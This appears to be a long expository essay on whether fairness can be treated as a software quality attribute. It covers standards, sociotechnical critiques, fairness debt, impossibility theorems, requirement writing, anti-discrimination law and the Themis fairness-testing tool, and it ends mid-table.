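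ISO and IEC deal with bias in more detail in a separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, which covers how to treat unwanted bias throughout the life of an AI system that classifies cases or predicts numbers. Teams can use it to design datasets, plan tests for bias, check models obtained from elsewhere, monitor systems in operation and document their decisions. IEEE 7003-2024 likewise sets out processes for dealing with algorithmic bias. Brun and Meliou wanted engineers to do much of this work, and a team can do it without settling whether fairness belongs to the product or to its use.

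A process is not a measure of the result, however. ISO and IEC plan to provide measures for the models in 25059 in a new edition of another standard, 25058. ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft. Even if the new edition includes a measure of fairness, it may not specify how large a gap is acceptable. The draft of 25023 sets no pass marks for any product quality, because the right values depend on the system and its users' needs.

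## The case that fairness is not a property of software

Critics, mostly from the social sciences, argue that software is the wrong thing to evaluate for fairness. They disagree both with engineers who call fairness a quality and with standards bodies that treat it as an effect of use, since both groups expect an evaluation of software to cover it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make the best-known version of this argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They write that fairness and justice belong to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice and are "not properties of the technical tools within". They consider it a category error to call a program fair apart from its setting.

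"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" criticizes research on fair machine learning, but its argument applies equally to Brun and Meliou, who want engineers to check a program's decisions against fairness conditions. Two of its authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, helped write one of the papers it uses as an example of the problem.

### Five traps

Computer science students learn early to describe a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and to ignore everything else. This is abstraction, and large programs would be impossible without it. Selbst and colleagues argue that it also hides what people need to know to judge fairness. They describe five resulting errors, which they call traps.

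The *framing trap* is evaluating the fairness of too small a system. Some US courts give judges a risk score to help decide whom to release before trial. Suppose the software recommends releasing 70 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If the judges follow every recommendation for group A but detain 20 of the 70 people recommended for release in group B, 70 percent of group A are released but only 50 percent of group B. A guarantee that the software recommends release equally often for both groups would still be true, but it would not help the 20 people the judges detained.

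Programmers fall into the *portability trap* because they value code that works anywhere. The same algorithm can predict who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee. Researchers have designed fairness methods to be just as reusable, such as a "fair wrapper" that works with any classifier. But the errors that matter differ between settings. An employer who shortlists an unsuitable candidate wastes an hour on an interview, whereas a defendant with a wrongly high risk score may stay in jail. Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.

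The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Dismissing a worker because of their race is discrimination, but dismissing the same worker for theft is not. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish them. People also keep arguing about what fairness requires, and change their minds, while a program applies whichever definition its developers chose.

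The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that software changes the setting it enters. Some judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and others may resist it. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness may lead judges to think more about locking up dangerous people and less about rehabilitation, for which they have no score. Defendants may lie on the questionnaire used to calculate the score. Testers who run the program before its release won't see these effects.

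Finally, the *solutionism trap* is assuming that the answer must be technical. If the aim is to jail fewer people before trial, a state could presume release for everyone charged with a non-violent crime, without scoring them. A team that begins by designing the score never compares it with that policy.

All five come from habits that serve engineers well elsewhere. A good specification defines its terms, and a good component works in many programs without its developer needing to know the rest of each program.

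Selbst and colleagues offer arguments and examples, not measurements. They cite research showing that judges follow risk scores inconsistently, but they do not show how often a tool that passes a fairness test still leads to unfair decisions. The framing trap does not depend on such figures, because the arithmetic alone shows that equal recommendations can lead to unequal release. The ripple effects are more speculative, and someone would have to study a particular court to find out which occur.

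### Comparing the two literatures

In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared how software engineers and scholars in the human sciences think about fairness. They examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering and 25 studies from fields such as sociology, law, anthropology and communication. They recorded each text's definition of fairness, expected benefits, recommended practices and reported obstacles. They had also planned to compare metrics, but dropped that question for the human sciences because it did not apply.

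All 45 engineering reviews define fairness by the distribution of results, which should not unjustly favour or harm any person or group. Nineteen also define it as a formal property of the system, and an overlapping 19 refer to how the decision is made. Of the 25 studies from the human sciences, 23 treat fairness as shaped by history, institutions and power. On this view, a program can satisfy a fairness metric and still be unjust because it operates within an unjust arrangement.

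The recommendations differ too. Of the engineering reviews, 39 recommend changing the algorithm or model, and only two recommend eliciting fairness requirements. In the human sciences, 16 studies recommend bringing several perspectives into design, and 11 recommend involving the people whom a technology affects. Seven argue that developers should refuse to build some technologies, a practice that does not appear among those from the engineering reviews.

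The contrast partly reflects how Valença and de Souza Santos chose their samples. One of their two inclusion criteria for the human sciences was that a study criticise engineers' approaches to fair technology, so it is unsurprising that 20 of the 25 accuse AI practitioners of neglecting social complexity. They found these studies by searching Google Scholar for terms such as "injustice" and "algorithmic harm", which would be less likely to find a philosopher defending a statistical definition. The engineering sample contains only literature reviews, which may cover many of the same papers and may report definitions that the reviewers do not hold. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what either profession believes. The gap may also be narrower than it looks, since the difficulty the engineering reviews mention most often is that fairness depends on context.

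Valença and de Souza Santos illustrate the limits of metrics with a case from Rio de Janeiro, where several Uber drivers died after navigation software sent them through areas that militias controlled. They argue that no metric captures how an algorithm interacts with local violence. The deaths show how much a comparison of outcomes between groups can miss, but an engineer would probably call them a safety failure. The obvious fix, steering drivers away from dangerous areas, would also create a fairness problem because residents would find it harder to get a ride, much as Amazon's software once denied minority neighbourhoods same-day delivery.

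### Three separate claims

Critics often combine three claims: that no metric can capture fairness, that one should judge the institution and not its software, and that some systems should never exist. A person can accept any one of these claims without the others, and each has different consequences for engineers.

There is a good case that no metric captures the whole of fairness. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) lists rival ideals, including equal shares for everyone and allocation by need, effort or merit. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that researchers classify both sexism and anti-Black racism under "group fairness", although different laws and social processes have sustained them. A tester can use the same equation to compare approval rates for women and men, or for Black and white applicants, but it contains nothing about how either inequality arose,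 which matters to anyone who wants to end it.

Fairness can still be a quality attribute even though engineers cannot reduce it to a number. They cannot reduce maintainability to a number either, so they count symptoms such as duplicated code and long functions, and rely on experienced programmers' judgement for the rest.

The claim about institutions is closer to the standards' view of fairness as an effect of use, although the critics consider more of the surroundings, including laws, incentives and the distribution of power. Selbst and colleagues are less radical here than the phrase "category error" suggests. They deny only that a program is a large enough system to have the property of fairness. They write that one can analyse fairness as a property of a larger system that includes the people and institutions around the software. They would accept even a system with one technical element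 and one social one, such as a risk score and the judge who reads it.

Some proponents of this view compare software apart from the setting where it is used to a mobile phone without a network, which cannot make a call however well designed it is. The comparison is reasonable, but the phone itself can also be defective. A phone with a broken aerial is faulty everywhere, and engineers can say the same of lending software that lowers applicants' scores because of their race.

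*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to several fields of AI research other than fairness, including AI safety. If researchers can make the same mistakes about safety, the traps justify care with abstraction, but they are a weak reason to remove only fairness from the list of software qualities.

### Systems that should not exist

The argument for refusing to build a technology differs from the others because it can hold even if the metrics are perfect and the institution applies them honestly. The seven studies that Valença and de Souza Santos found give surveillance as an example of a technology that nobody can make fair.

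Suppose a city wants cameras on every street that recognise each passer-by. Every day 50,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, walk past, and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 people in each group to somebody on a police list. That makes 50 false matches a day in each group, so the system passes any test that compares error rates. Suppose also that the city spreads its cameras evenly. If it put most of them where group B lives, that group would suffer more of the errors, and one could object to that as unfair use.

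A resident could still object that the police would know who had attended a protest or visited a clinic. Reducing the error rate to zero would eliminate the 100 daily mistakes, but it would also give the police a complete record of everyone's movements. The objection grows stronger as the software gets better at recognising people, so no measure of how evenly the software spreads its errors can reflect it.

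It is less clear that the objection concerns fairness. A liberal might say that the system is fair but oppressive, because the cameras violate privacy and freedom. Many scholars in the human sciences would reply that giving the police such power over everyone else makes the system unfair. They are using "fairness" in a wider sense, and neither side can refute the other by testing the software. Both could agree that a good score for equal accuracy is not a reason to install the cameras.

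The case for refusal also shows a limit of quality attributes in general. Engineers use them to judge how well a product is made for its purpose, and have to judge the purpose separately. Spyware can be reliable, secure and easy to maintain, and nobody takes this as a reason to build it. If fairness cannot settle whether the cameras should exist, it shares that limit with reliability.

Refusing to build a tool is easier to defend when the alternative is harmless. Without the cameras, people would walk down the street unrecorded, but a judge who had no risk score would still have to decide whom to release. The judge would rely on personal judgement and a probation officer's recommendation, and Selbst and colleagues accept that such judgements are open to bias. They therefore tell researchers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process and with other policies. They also recognise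 that a team may have no choice, as in Pennsylvania, where the law requires a risk assessment for sentencing.

### How engineers can reply

A measure can leave out most of what fairness means and still expose a wrong. E-Verify's error rates left out the history and politics of immigration, but they showed that the system treated naturalised citizens unequally. Even Valença and de Souza Santos say that metrics help detect bias. A large gap between groups is a good reason to investigate, though a small one does not prove that a system is fair.

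Selbst and colleagues worry that if developers and their clients agree that some formula defines fairness, they may stop looking for unfairness once the program satisfies it. They borrow the term "rhetorical closure" from the sociology of technology for cases like this, where a group declares a problem solved and moves on. Engineers can reduce this risk by stating the decision and setting that a result covers, as Selbst and colleagues recommend at a minimum.

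Engineers also control some causes of unfairness and can be held responsible for them. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) concludes that social and technical components both play a part in discrimination and in ensuring fairness. An employer who bars a worker during an E-Verify dispute is responsible for that decision, but the developers are responsible for the false flag that started the dispute if their software could not handle a European date. They could fix that bug without a theory of institutions.

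Setting requirements can also cover more than the program. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that safety engineers use to find dangerous conditions before anyone gets hurt in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*. Analysts and staff first map a whole process, including the people in it. They then look for places where it could treat someone unfairly, rate how serious and likely each hazard is, and propose changes.

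Broccia and colleagues applied this to recruitment at an international machinery company and a public university, and found hazards in up to 27 percent of the elements of a process. Their remedies included independent review and collective decisions, which change the organisation rather than its software. Staff thought the hazards relevant and most of the remedies appropriate, but warned that circumstances might prevent the organisations from adopting them. These opinions do not show that candidates were treated more fairly afterwards. Still, the study is evidence that engineers can study the institution itself, as the critics ask.

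Requirements engineers can also advise a client to build nothing. Selbst and colleagues propose that teams consider the five traps in reverse order, which means asking whether technology suits the problem before designing anything. Engineers can easily ask this early in a project, when they find out what the client needs, but they can't enforce their advice. A city that asks for street cameras has probably made up its mind, and if one firm advises against them, the city can hire another.

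### Fairness debt

De Souza Santos, Fronchetti and colleagues (2024) take a position between the engineers and their critics in *Software Fairness Debt*. They call fairness a quality attribute, but they consider social causes and harms as well as technical ones. They base their main idea on technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and make software harder to change later. The principal is the work needed to remove the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work it causes the project until someone does. Society bears much of the burden of fairness debt.

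The concept of fairness debt came out of a review of 39 studies from leading software engineering conferences and journals. The review lists eight causes of unfairness: bias in developers' thinking, requirements, design, historical data, models, training data, testing and society. Societal bias matters most to the critics, but only two of the studies mention it, compared with 14 for design and 10 for training data. Fifteen of the studies give no explicit example of the discrimination they are meant to address. Fairness debt therefore includes social causes in principle, but the research behind it rarely covers them.

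A later study, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), looked for early signs of the debt by questioning 25 professionals who worked on four AI projects at a software company based in Brazil. It identified six warning signs, including one it calls context oversimplification. For example, a team might train a system on images with controlled lighting or on data from a single culture, and treat this as a minor technical choice. Developers who watch for this sign have some protection against the portability trap. However, the interviewers listed the types of bias from the earlier framework and asked for examples, so the answers are not independent support for that framework.

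Comparing fairness debt to technical debt is misleading in several ways, although it makes fairness debt easy to explain to managers, who already understand technical debt. A borrower knows about the loan, and de Souza Santos and colleagues define fairness debt as the result of choices that "offer short-term benefits". But when a team inherits bias from old records or from society, it is possible that nobody chose it and that nobody on the team benefited from it. *Foresight for ethical AI* describes an earlier, related idea, "ethical debt", which builds up when developers presume that their product is ethical and overlook the consequences until harm appears.

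Borrowers also normally repay their own debts, but Fiesler observes in *AI has social consequences, but who pays the price?* that the people who incur ethical debt are rarely the ones who suffer its consequences.

The metaphor also treats the work of repair and the harm to people as the same thing. Suppose a faulty rule causes a bank to refuse 20 creditworthy applicants a year, and a programmer could correct it in two weeks. After five years the correction might still take two weeks, but the bank would have refused 100 people. De Souza Santos and colleagues write that fairness debt makes later changes "costly or unfeasible", which would not be true of this bank and was not true of Amazon's delivery service. When programmers pay off technical debt, their software is as good as if they had never taken the shortcut. Correcting the lending rule would not help the 100 people unless the bank also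 found them and made amends.

De Souza Santos and colleagues note that technical debt can be a good investment for a team that manages it well. A company that treated fairness the same way might release biased software early and plan to fix it later. The company would benefit from the early release, but the people its software judged would be subject to its bias until the fix.

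## Whether fairness can be specified as a requirement

Engineers, standards bodies and critics first disagree about who decides what fairness requires of a program. The 2022 survey *Fairness Testing* defines a fairness bug as a departure from the required fairness conditions, and states that these conditions depend on the definition of fairness the developers adopt. Suppose two banks use identical copies of a loan program that ignores an applicant's group and approves 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. One bank requires equal approval rates, while the other requires only that the program ignore group. By the survey's definition, only the first bank's copy has a fairness bug, and that bank could remove the bug by dropping its requirement, without changing the program.

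Fairness bugs, like other bugs, depend on requirements, but nearly everyone agrees that a payroll program should not crash, and there is no such agreement about which approval rates are fair. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) describes defining the fairness conditions as the first step of fairness testing, and leaves that step to engineers. If fairness is an effect of how software is used, as the standards treat it, engineers would have to repeat the step for every setting. Selbst and colleagues would object if a team then treated its formula as the full meaning of fairness.

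Xiao and colleagues seem to avoid the problem by treating bias as a loss of accuracy, which everybody wants to prevent. However, this definition covers only bias that causes mistakes. If everyone above the loan program's income threshold would repay and nobody below it would, the program makes no mistakes, so its gap of 30 percentage points is not a defect under this definition.

### Conditions that cannot all hold

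A bank cannot meet every fairness condition at once. For example, dividing its 90 loans equally between groups A and B conflicts with causal fairness. If the bank still ranks applicants by income within each group, it needs a higher cut-off for group A than for group B, so anyone whose income falls between the two cut-offs gets a loan only if they belong to group B.

The original program passed the causal test, but the new one fails it on at least 30 of the 200 records. This is because the 15 people in group A who lost their loans would get them if they were in group B, and the 15 in group B who gained loans would lose them if they were in group A. The bank could satisfy both conditions by lending to nobody, a solution that Brun and Meliou dismiss as degenerate. Choosing 90 borrowers at random would also satisfy both conditions on average, but it would not help the bank select people who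 are likely to repay.

A dispute about court software led to a more general result. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally reliable for both races, because similar shares of the black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. Researchers call this equal reliability *predictive parity*.

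Both sides had a point, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the program could not have satisfied them both. The proof rests on one equation, which is easier to follow in terms of loans. For each group, let

- p be the share of applicants who would repay;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved applicants who would repay;
- FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of those who would repay whom the bank refuses;
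- FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of those who would not repay whom the bank approves.

Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

A program cannot have the same positive predictive value (PPV), false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) for two groups, except in two cases given by *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022). Either the groups have the same base rate (p), or the program makes no false positive errors, as with a bank that never makes a bad loan.

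Take the version of the loan example in which 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay, and suppose the bank buys a better program with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved | 80 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved but would not repay | 8 | 5 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay (PPV) | 90% | 90% |
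| Share of those who would repay who are approved (1 − FNR) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of those who would not repay who are approved (FPR) | 40% | 10% |

The program satisfies both predictive parity and equal opportunity, which *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out are compatible. But as the last row shows, someone who would not repay is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. If the bank brought that rate down to 10 percent in group A by cutting its bad loans there from 8 to 2, then 72 of its 74 borrowers in the group, or 97 percent, would repay, and predictive parity would fail.

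In the data Chouldechova analysed on 6,150 Broward County defendants, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a tool with equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Moving the cut-off for "high risk" would not remove the imbalance in errors as long as predictive parity held.

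Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. The second is that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who would not repay. They showed that a program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups repay at the same rate.

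The loan figures show why. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of those who would not. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate:

Group A: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8

Group B: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means that the bank knows in advance exactly who will repay. A program that comes close to meeting all three conditions must have either nearly perfect predictions or groups with nearly equal repayment rates. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so the bank could not avoid it by returning the decisions to its loan officers.

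### Are these conflicts unusual?

Engineers are used to conflicting requirements, such as security and ease of use, and Brun and Meliou suggest that simulation and optimisation could help teams find a good compromise over fairness too. But while everyone can agree that requiring a second password makes a bank's website more secure and harder to use, people disagree about whether its lending becomes fairer when approval rates for two groups change from 60 and 30 percent to 45 percent each. Optimisation can't resolve that disagreement, because someone has to choose what to optimise before the program can run.

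A single quality attribute can also contain conflicting aims. In security, locking an account after three wrong passwords keeps intruders out but lets a vandal lock out the owner by deliberately failing to log in. In performance, processing payments in large batches completes more of them per hour but makes each customer wait longer. Engineers accept both aims as part of the attribute and ask the client which matters more.

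Two fairness requirements can conflict even when both are desirable. A court may want a high-risk label to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for every race, and may also want defendants who would not reoffend to face the same risk of being wrongly labelled high-risk, whatever their race. It would regret giving up either, but it can use Chouldechova's equation to calculate how much of one it must give up for the other.

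The conflict is different in kind when one side rejects the other's condition altogether. Someone who thinks lenders should consider only the ability to repay believes that equalising approval rates wrongs the 15 people in group A who lose their loans. They do not see equal rates as a good thing that the bank reluctantly gave up. By contrast, a customer who cares only about quick replies does not think that handling more payments per hour makes a system slow.

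The bank can still write a requirement despite this deeper disagreement, because it can state either condition exactly. Its engineers have no technical reason to prefer one, so someone with the authority to choose has to make the decision and can then answer for it.

The theorems also leave some room for compromise. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues note in *Fair Enough?* that a system may be able to keep the disparities on several metrics small even if it cannot remove them all. How small they can be depends on the data. The repayment rates of 80 and 50 percent leave the bank much less room than rates of 80 and 78 percent would.

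### Writing a requirement that engineers can verify

*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bad requirement for a loan system: applicants "are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". The requirement does not specify a metric, and "financial background" might cover income, employment history or address, any of which can be a proxy for a sensitive attribute. Taken literally, the requirement would also stop a lender from asking whether applicants can afford the loan.

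Ramadan and colleagues want a requirement to specify four things: whom it protects, which characteristics should not count, which data the system may use even if the result is unequal, and which notion of fairness applies. Engineers also need a threshold, and a reason helps anyone who later has to interpret or revise the requirement. For the loan program, the bank might write:

| Part | Requirement |
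|---|---|
| Population | All adults who complete an application for a personal loan in a given quarter |
| Metric | The share who receive a loan among those who would repay it, calculated separately for groups A and B |
| Threshold | A difference of no more than five percentage points |
| Permitted data | Income, debts and payment history, but not the applicant's group |
| Reason | People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in either group |

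The bank would also have to state how it will estimate repayment among the people it refuses, for example by lending to a small random sample of them.

In the version of the example where 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay, the original program approves 75 percent of those people in group A and 60 percent in group B. Because of this 15-point gap, the program now has a fairness bug. The engineers can look for a cause, and might find that by using income alone, the program misses low earners who reliably pay their bills. There are 20 such people in each group. If the program could use payment history to identify and approve 15 of them in each group, the rates would rise to 94 and 90 percent and the program would pass. Nobody in group A would lose a loan, provided that the bank could fund 30 more.

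The bank would then lend to 75 people in group A and 45 in group B. Someone who thinks approval rates should be equal would still call this unfair, but could see from the stated reason which decision to challenge.

An exact requirement can also miss unfairness that its writers would have wanted to prevent. Brun and Meliou imagine a program that lends to all the tall applicants and none of the short ones in one race, and does the reverse in another. The two races can have equal approval rates even though the program discriminates. A more realistic problem arises when people belong to several groups. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 50 in each of four subgroups, and approves 10 black women, 35 black men, 35 white women and 10 white men. Women, men, black applicants and white applicants all have an approval rate of 45 percent, but the rate for black women is 20 percent.

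Requiring parity for every subgroup is seldom practical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and many of them would contain too few applicants for a reliable comparison. The bank has to decide in advance which subgroups to examine. It also has to decide how to divide applicants by age, because comparing people under and over 40 could give different results from comparing ten narrower bands.

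Regoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, conclude from choices like these that a demand for fair algorithms is by itself "nearly meaningless". They regard most of the decisions it leaves open as social, and think data scientists should not have to make them alone.

### Methods for choosing a condition

Baresi, Criscuolo and Ghezzi (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software*, propose a decision tree that uses questions about a system to choose a suitable definition of fairness. Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang, in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe how it works. The first question is whether past knowledge is relevant. If it is, the user decides whether to focus on the system's correct predictions, its wrong ones or both. A user who focuses on wrong predictions must then choose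 between negative and positive ones and decide how conservative the system's decisions should be. If past knowledge is not relevant, the user considers only the predictions and the attributes that may legitimately affect them. The tree covers twelve definitions.

A bank's managers could answer such questions more easily than they could choose between twelve formulas. But to answer the first one, they already have to settle much of the dispute. A manager who trusts the bank's repayment records will probably end up with a definition like equal opportunity. One who thinks the records reflect years of unequal treatment will reject them and end up with a definition closer to statistical parity. The tree shows what follows from each view but gives neither manager a reason to change their mind.

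Baresi and colleagues made a preliminary assessment of their tree in a real-world setting. Criscuolo and colleagues have since added seven causal definitions to it, and acknowledge that nobody has validated the larger tree in practice. Barr and colleagues offer a flowchart based on twelve criteria, including bias in the data. According to Regoli and colleagues, people who design such diagrams warn against treating them as firm rules.

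*ReFAIR* describes a tool that identifies the sensitive attributes likely to matter in user stories, the short descriptions of features that many teams use as requirements. This could remind a team to consider age or sex before building anything.

Ramadan and colleagues propose going further with two knowledge graphs, which are networks of concepts and relationships that software can search. One would hold general knowledge about fairness and the law, and the other would cover a particular field such as lending. Engineers would use the graphs to fill in the blanks of a standard sentence, and other tools would check the system's design against the resulting requirement. For example, if a graph recorded income as a proxy for age, a tool could flag a design that sends applicants with incomes above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another.

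Such checks could find problems that are hard to see in any single component. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank that uses nationality to assess the risk of money laundering, as regulations allow. If the risk score then goes to a program that sets credit limits, nationality can affect people's limits even though that program never reads their nationality. A design check could trace that flow of data before anyone wrote the code.

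The framework is still a plan. It is modeled on one from security, where a similar graph is used to update a system's requirements when somebody discovers that an encryption method is weak. Experts can usually agree that an encryption method is broken, but they disagree about whether a lender may rely on income when income differs by race, so whoever maintains the graph would have to take a side. The graph would make that decision easier to find and apply consistently, but also easier to mistake for settled knowledge.

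Practitioners' documents suggest that exact fairness requirements are uncommon. For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos extracted 686 passages from 65 documents, which they found in the first 100 results of each of four web searches in July 2025. Of the 78 passages about what fairness requirements mean, 18 define fairness as non-discrimination or equal treatment, another 18 describe it as dependent on context or ethics, and 17 give formal or statistical definitions.

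The same documents discuss repairing bias more than specifying fairness, with 55 passages on techniques for reducing bias during model training and 14 on requirements and policy principles. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that practice is mainly reactive. But their evidence covers only what blogs, reports and guidelines discuss, and a team might write careful requirements without publishing anything about them. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, also calls for teams to agree on definitions and metrics with their stakeholders.

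### The law as a source of requirements

A bank might prefer to adopt whatever the law demands and leave the moral argument to legislators. The best-known legal threshold is the four-fifths rule from American recruitment. As Regoli and colleagues describe it, an acceptance rate for one group that is less than 80 percent of the favoured group's is evidence of "disparate impact", the American term for the unequal effect of a practice that does not explicitly distinguish between groups.

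If the bank applied this rule to loans, its original program would fail, because 30 percent is half of 60 percent. With 90 loans, it could barely pass by approving 50 people in group A and 40 in group B. That would change the outcome for 10 people in each group, compared with 15 for exact equality.

The choice of a ratio also affects which lenders pass. Approval rates of 2 and 1 percent fail the four-fifths rule although they are only one percentage point apart, while rates of 90 and 72 percent pass with a gap of 18 points. In the second case, the lender refuses 10 percent of one group and 28 percent of the other, so it would fail a similar rule based on the ratio of refusal rates.

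Failing the four-fifths rule is also only evidence of unlawful discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act lets an employer defend a practice that affects groups unequally by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the Supreme Court has changed how it interprets both terms. Federal policy also changes, and Barr and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI guided American organisations until the next president removed its obligations. An engineer who copies a threshold from the law therefore needs to record which field it applied to and when.

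European law gives developers even less that they could copy into a requirement. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) write that developers who ask what value of a metric is lawful will usually hear some version of "it depends". EU law distinguishes between direct discrimination, which treats someone worse on grounds of a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits excludes far more women than men. Direct discrimination is lawful only in a few exceptional cases, but an employer or lender can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

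If groups A and B were ethnic groups, the loan program's income threshold could count as indirect discrimination, and the bank would have to justify it. The simplest way to meet a requirement of equal approval rates is to give each group its own cut-off, but this could break the law and expose the bank to a claim of direct discrimination. The equal opportunity requirement above avoids this danger by excluding the applicant's group from the permitted data.

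Legal protection also varies by field. In the directives that Weerts and colleagues describe, age is a protected characteristic in employment but not in access to goods and services, where only ethnic origin and sex are protected. The same gap between old and young could therefore be unlawful in a hiring program but lawful in a lending one. The European Commission has proposed extending protection in credit to all the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and disability.

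In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that EU law is deliberately vague. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence to admit. Their decisions depend on the kind of harm, whether it affects a minority and the country's history. A program with a fixed metric and threshold could not make those judgements, and Wachter and colleagues think it should not be used to make them.

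They also recognise that this flexibility lets a company test its software with whichever metric makes it look best, so they propose a standard statistic, *conditional demographic disparity*, as common evidence for courts. It compares outcomes for different groups after allowing for factors that may legitimately affect the decision. In the loan example, there is no disparity after allowing for income, because the program approves everybody above the threshold and nobody below it. Without that allowance, the gap is 30 points. A judge would still have to decide whether income is a legitimate factor, which determines whether the statistic shows a disparity.

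Under this argument, the bank can still write its own requirement. Security engineers do something similar, because EU data protection law requires "appropriate" security without naming an encryption method. They choose a method, record their reasons and accept that a regulator may later find it inadequate. However, fairness engineers lack the wide professional agreement about adequate methods that security engineers can draw on.

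Barr and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines neither bias nor fairness, although it requires the documentation of a high-risk system to cover how well the system performs for particular groups. Ramadan and colleagues note that EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, so collecting the data needed to compare groups can itself be a legal problem.

Regoli and colleagues suggest that policymakers could agree on a list of legitimate variables for each field. Developers would then not have to decide for themselves whether they may use income in lending, for example. Such a list would need political agreement and regular review. If the list included income, the bank could go back to its original program and approve 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B.

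## Whether fairness can be tested like other qualities

A bank that has chosen a fairness requirement must still check whether its program meets it. Brun and Meliou expect this to be done mostly by testing, as it is for other qualities. Their main evidence comes from Themis, a tool that Galhotra and colleagues presented in 2017. Themis treats a program as a black box, so the tester needs only to run it and supply a schema that lists the input fields and their possible values.

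### How Themis measures discrimination

Themis calculates two scores. The *group discrimination score* is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates of any groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' approval rates, then

group score = max(p₁, p₂, …) − min(p₁, p₂, …)

A program that approves 65 percent of one group and 23 percent of another scores 42 percent. The *causal discrimination score* is the share of inputs for which changing the sensitive attribute, and nothing else, changes the output. To estimate it, Themis

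1. creates an applicant by choosing a random value for every field;
2. runs the program and stores the decision;
3. changes the sensitive attribute to each of its other values in turn, running the program each time, until the decision changes or the values run out;
4. counts the applicant if the decision changed;
5. repeats all this with new applicants until the estimate is precise enough.

To compute the group score, Themis fixes the sensitive attribute at one value, fills in the other fields at random and records the share of approvals. It then repeats this for the next value.

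Testing every possible applicant would take too long, so Themis samples. After a minimum number of applicants it starts to calculate a margin of error,

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

where p is the share counted so far, r is the number of applicants tested, and z depends on the confidence the tester wants (1.96 for 95 percent). It stops when the margin falls below a limit that the tester has set.

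A tester may also want to know which attributes a program discriminates on, alone or in combination. Thirteen attributes have 8,191 combinations. Themis starts with single attributes, and once discrimination on one of them exceeds the tester's limit, it skips every larger set that contains that attribute. This is safe because adding an attribute only adds ways to change the decision. If changing race alters the decision for 80 percent of applicants, then changing race, age or both must alter it for at least 80 percent.

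Galhotra and colleagues report that pruning reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for group scores and 148 for causal scores. A few extreme cases inflate these averages. For one program, the number of group tests fell from about 6.1 million to 461, while for several others it fell by less than half. The geometric means, which give extreme cases less weight, are 151 for group scores and 26 for causal scores.

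### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight programs, trained on two public datasets. Some predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the others predicted from German bank records whether a person's credit was good. Eight versions used standard machine learning methods, and the other 12 used methods designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender.

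These are the scores of five of the versions trained on census data:

| Program | Race, group score | Race, causal score | Gender, group score | Gender, causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree constrained on gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Decision tree constrained on race | 2.28% | 1.78% | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| Naive Bayes constrained on gender | 2.43% | 2.91% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
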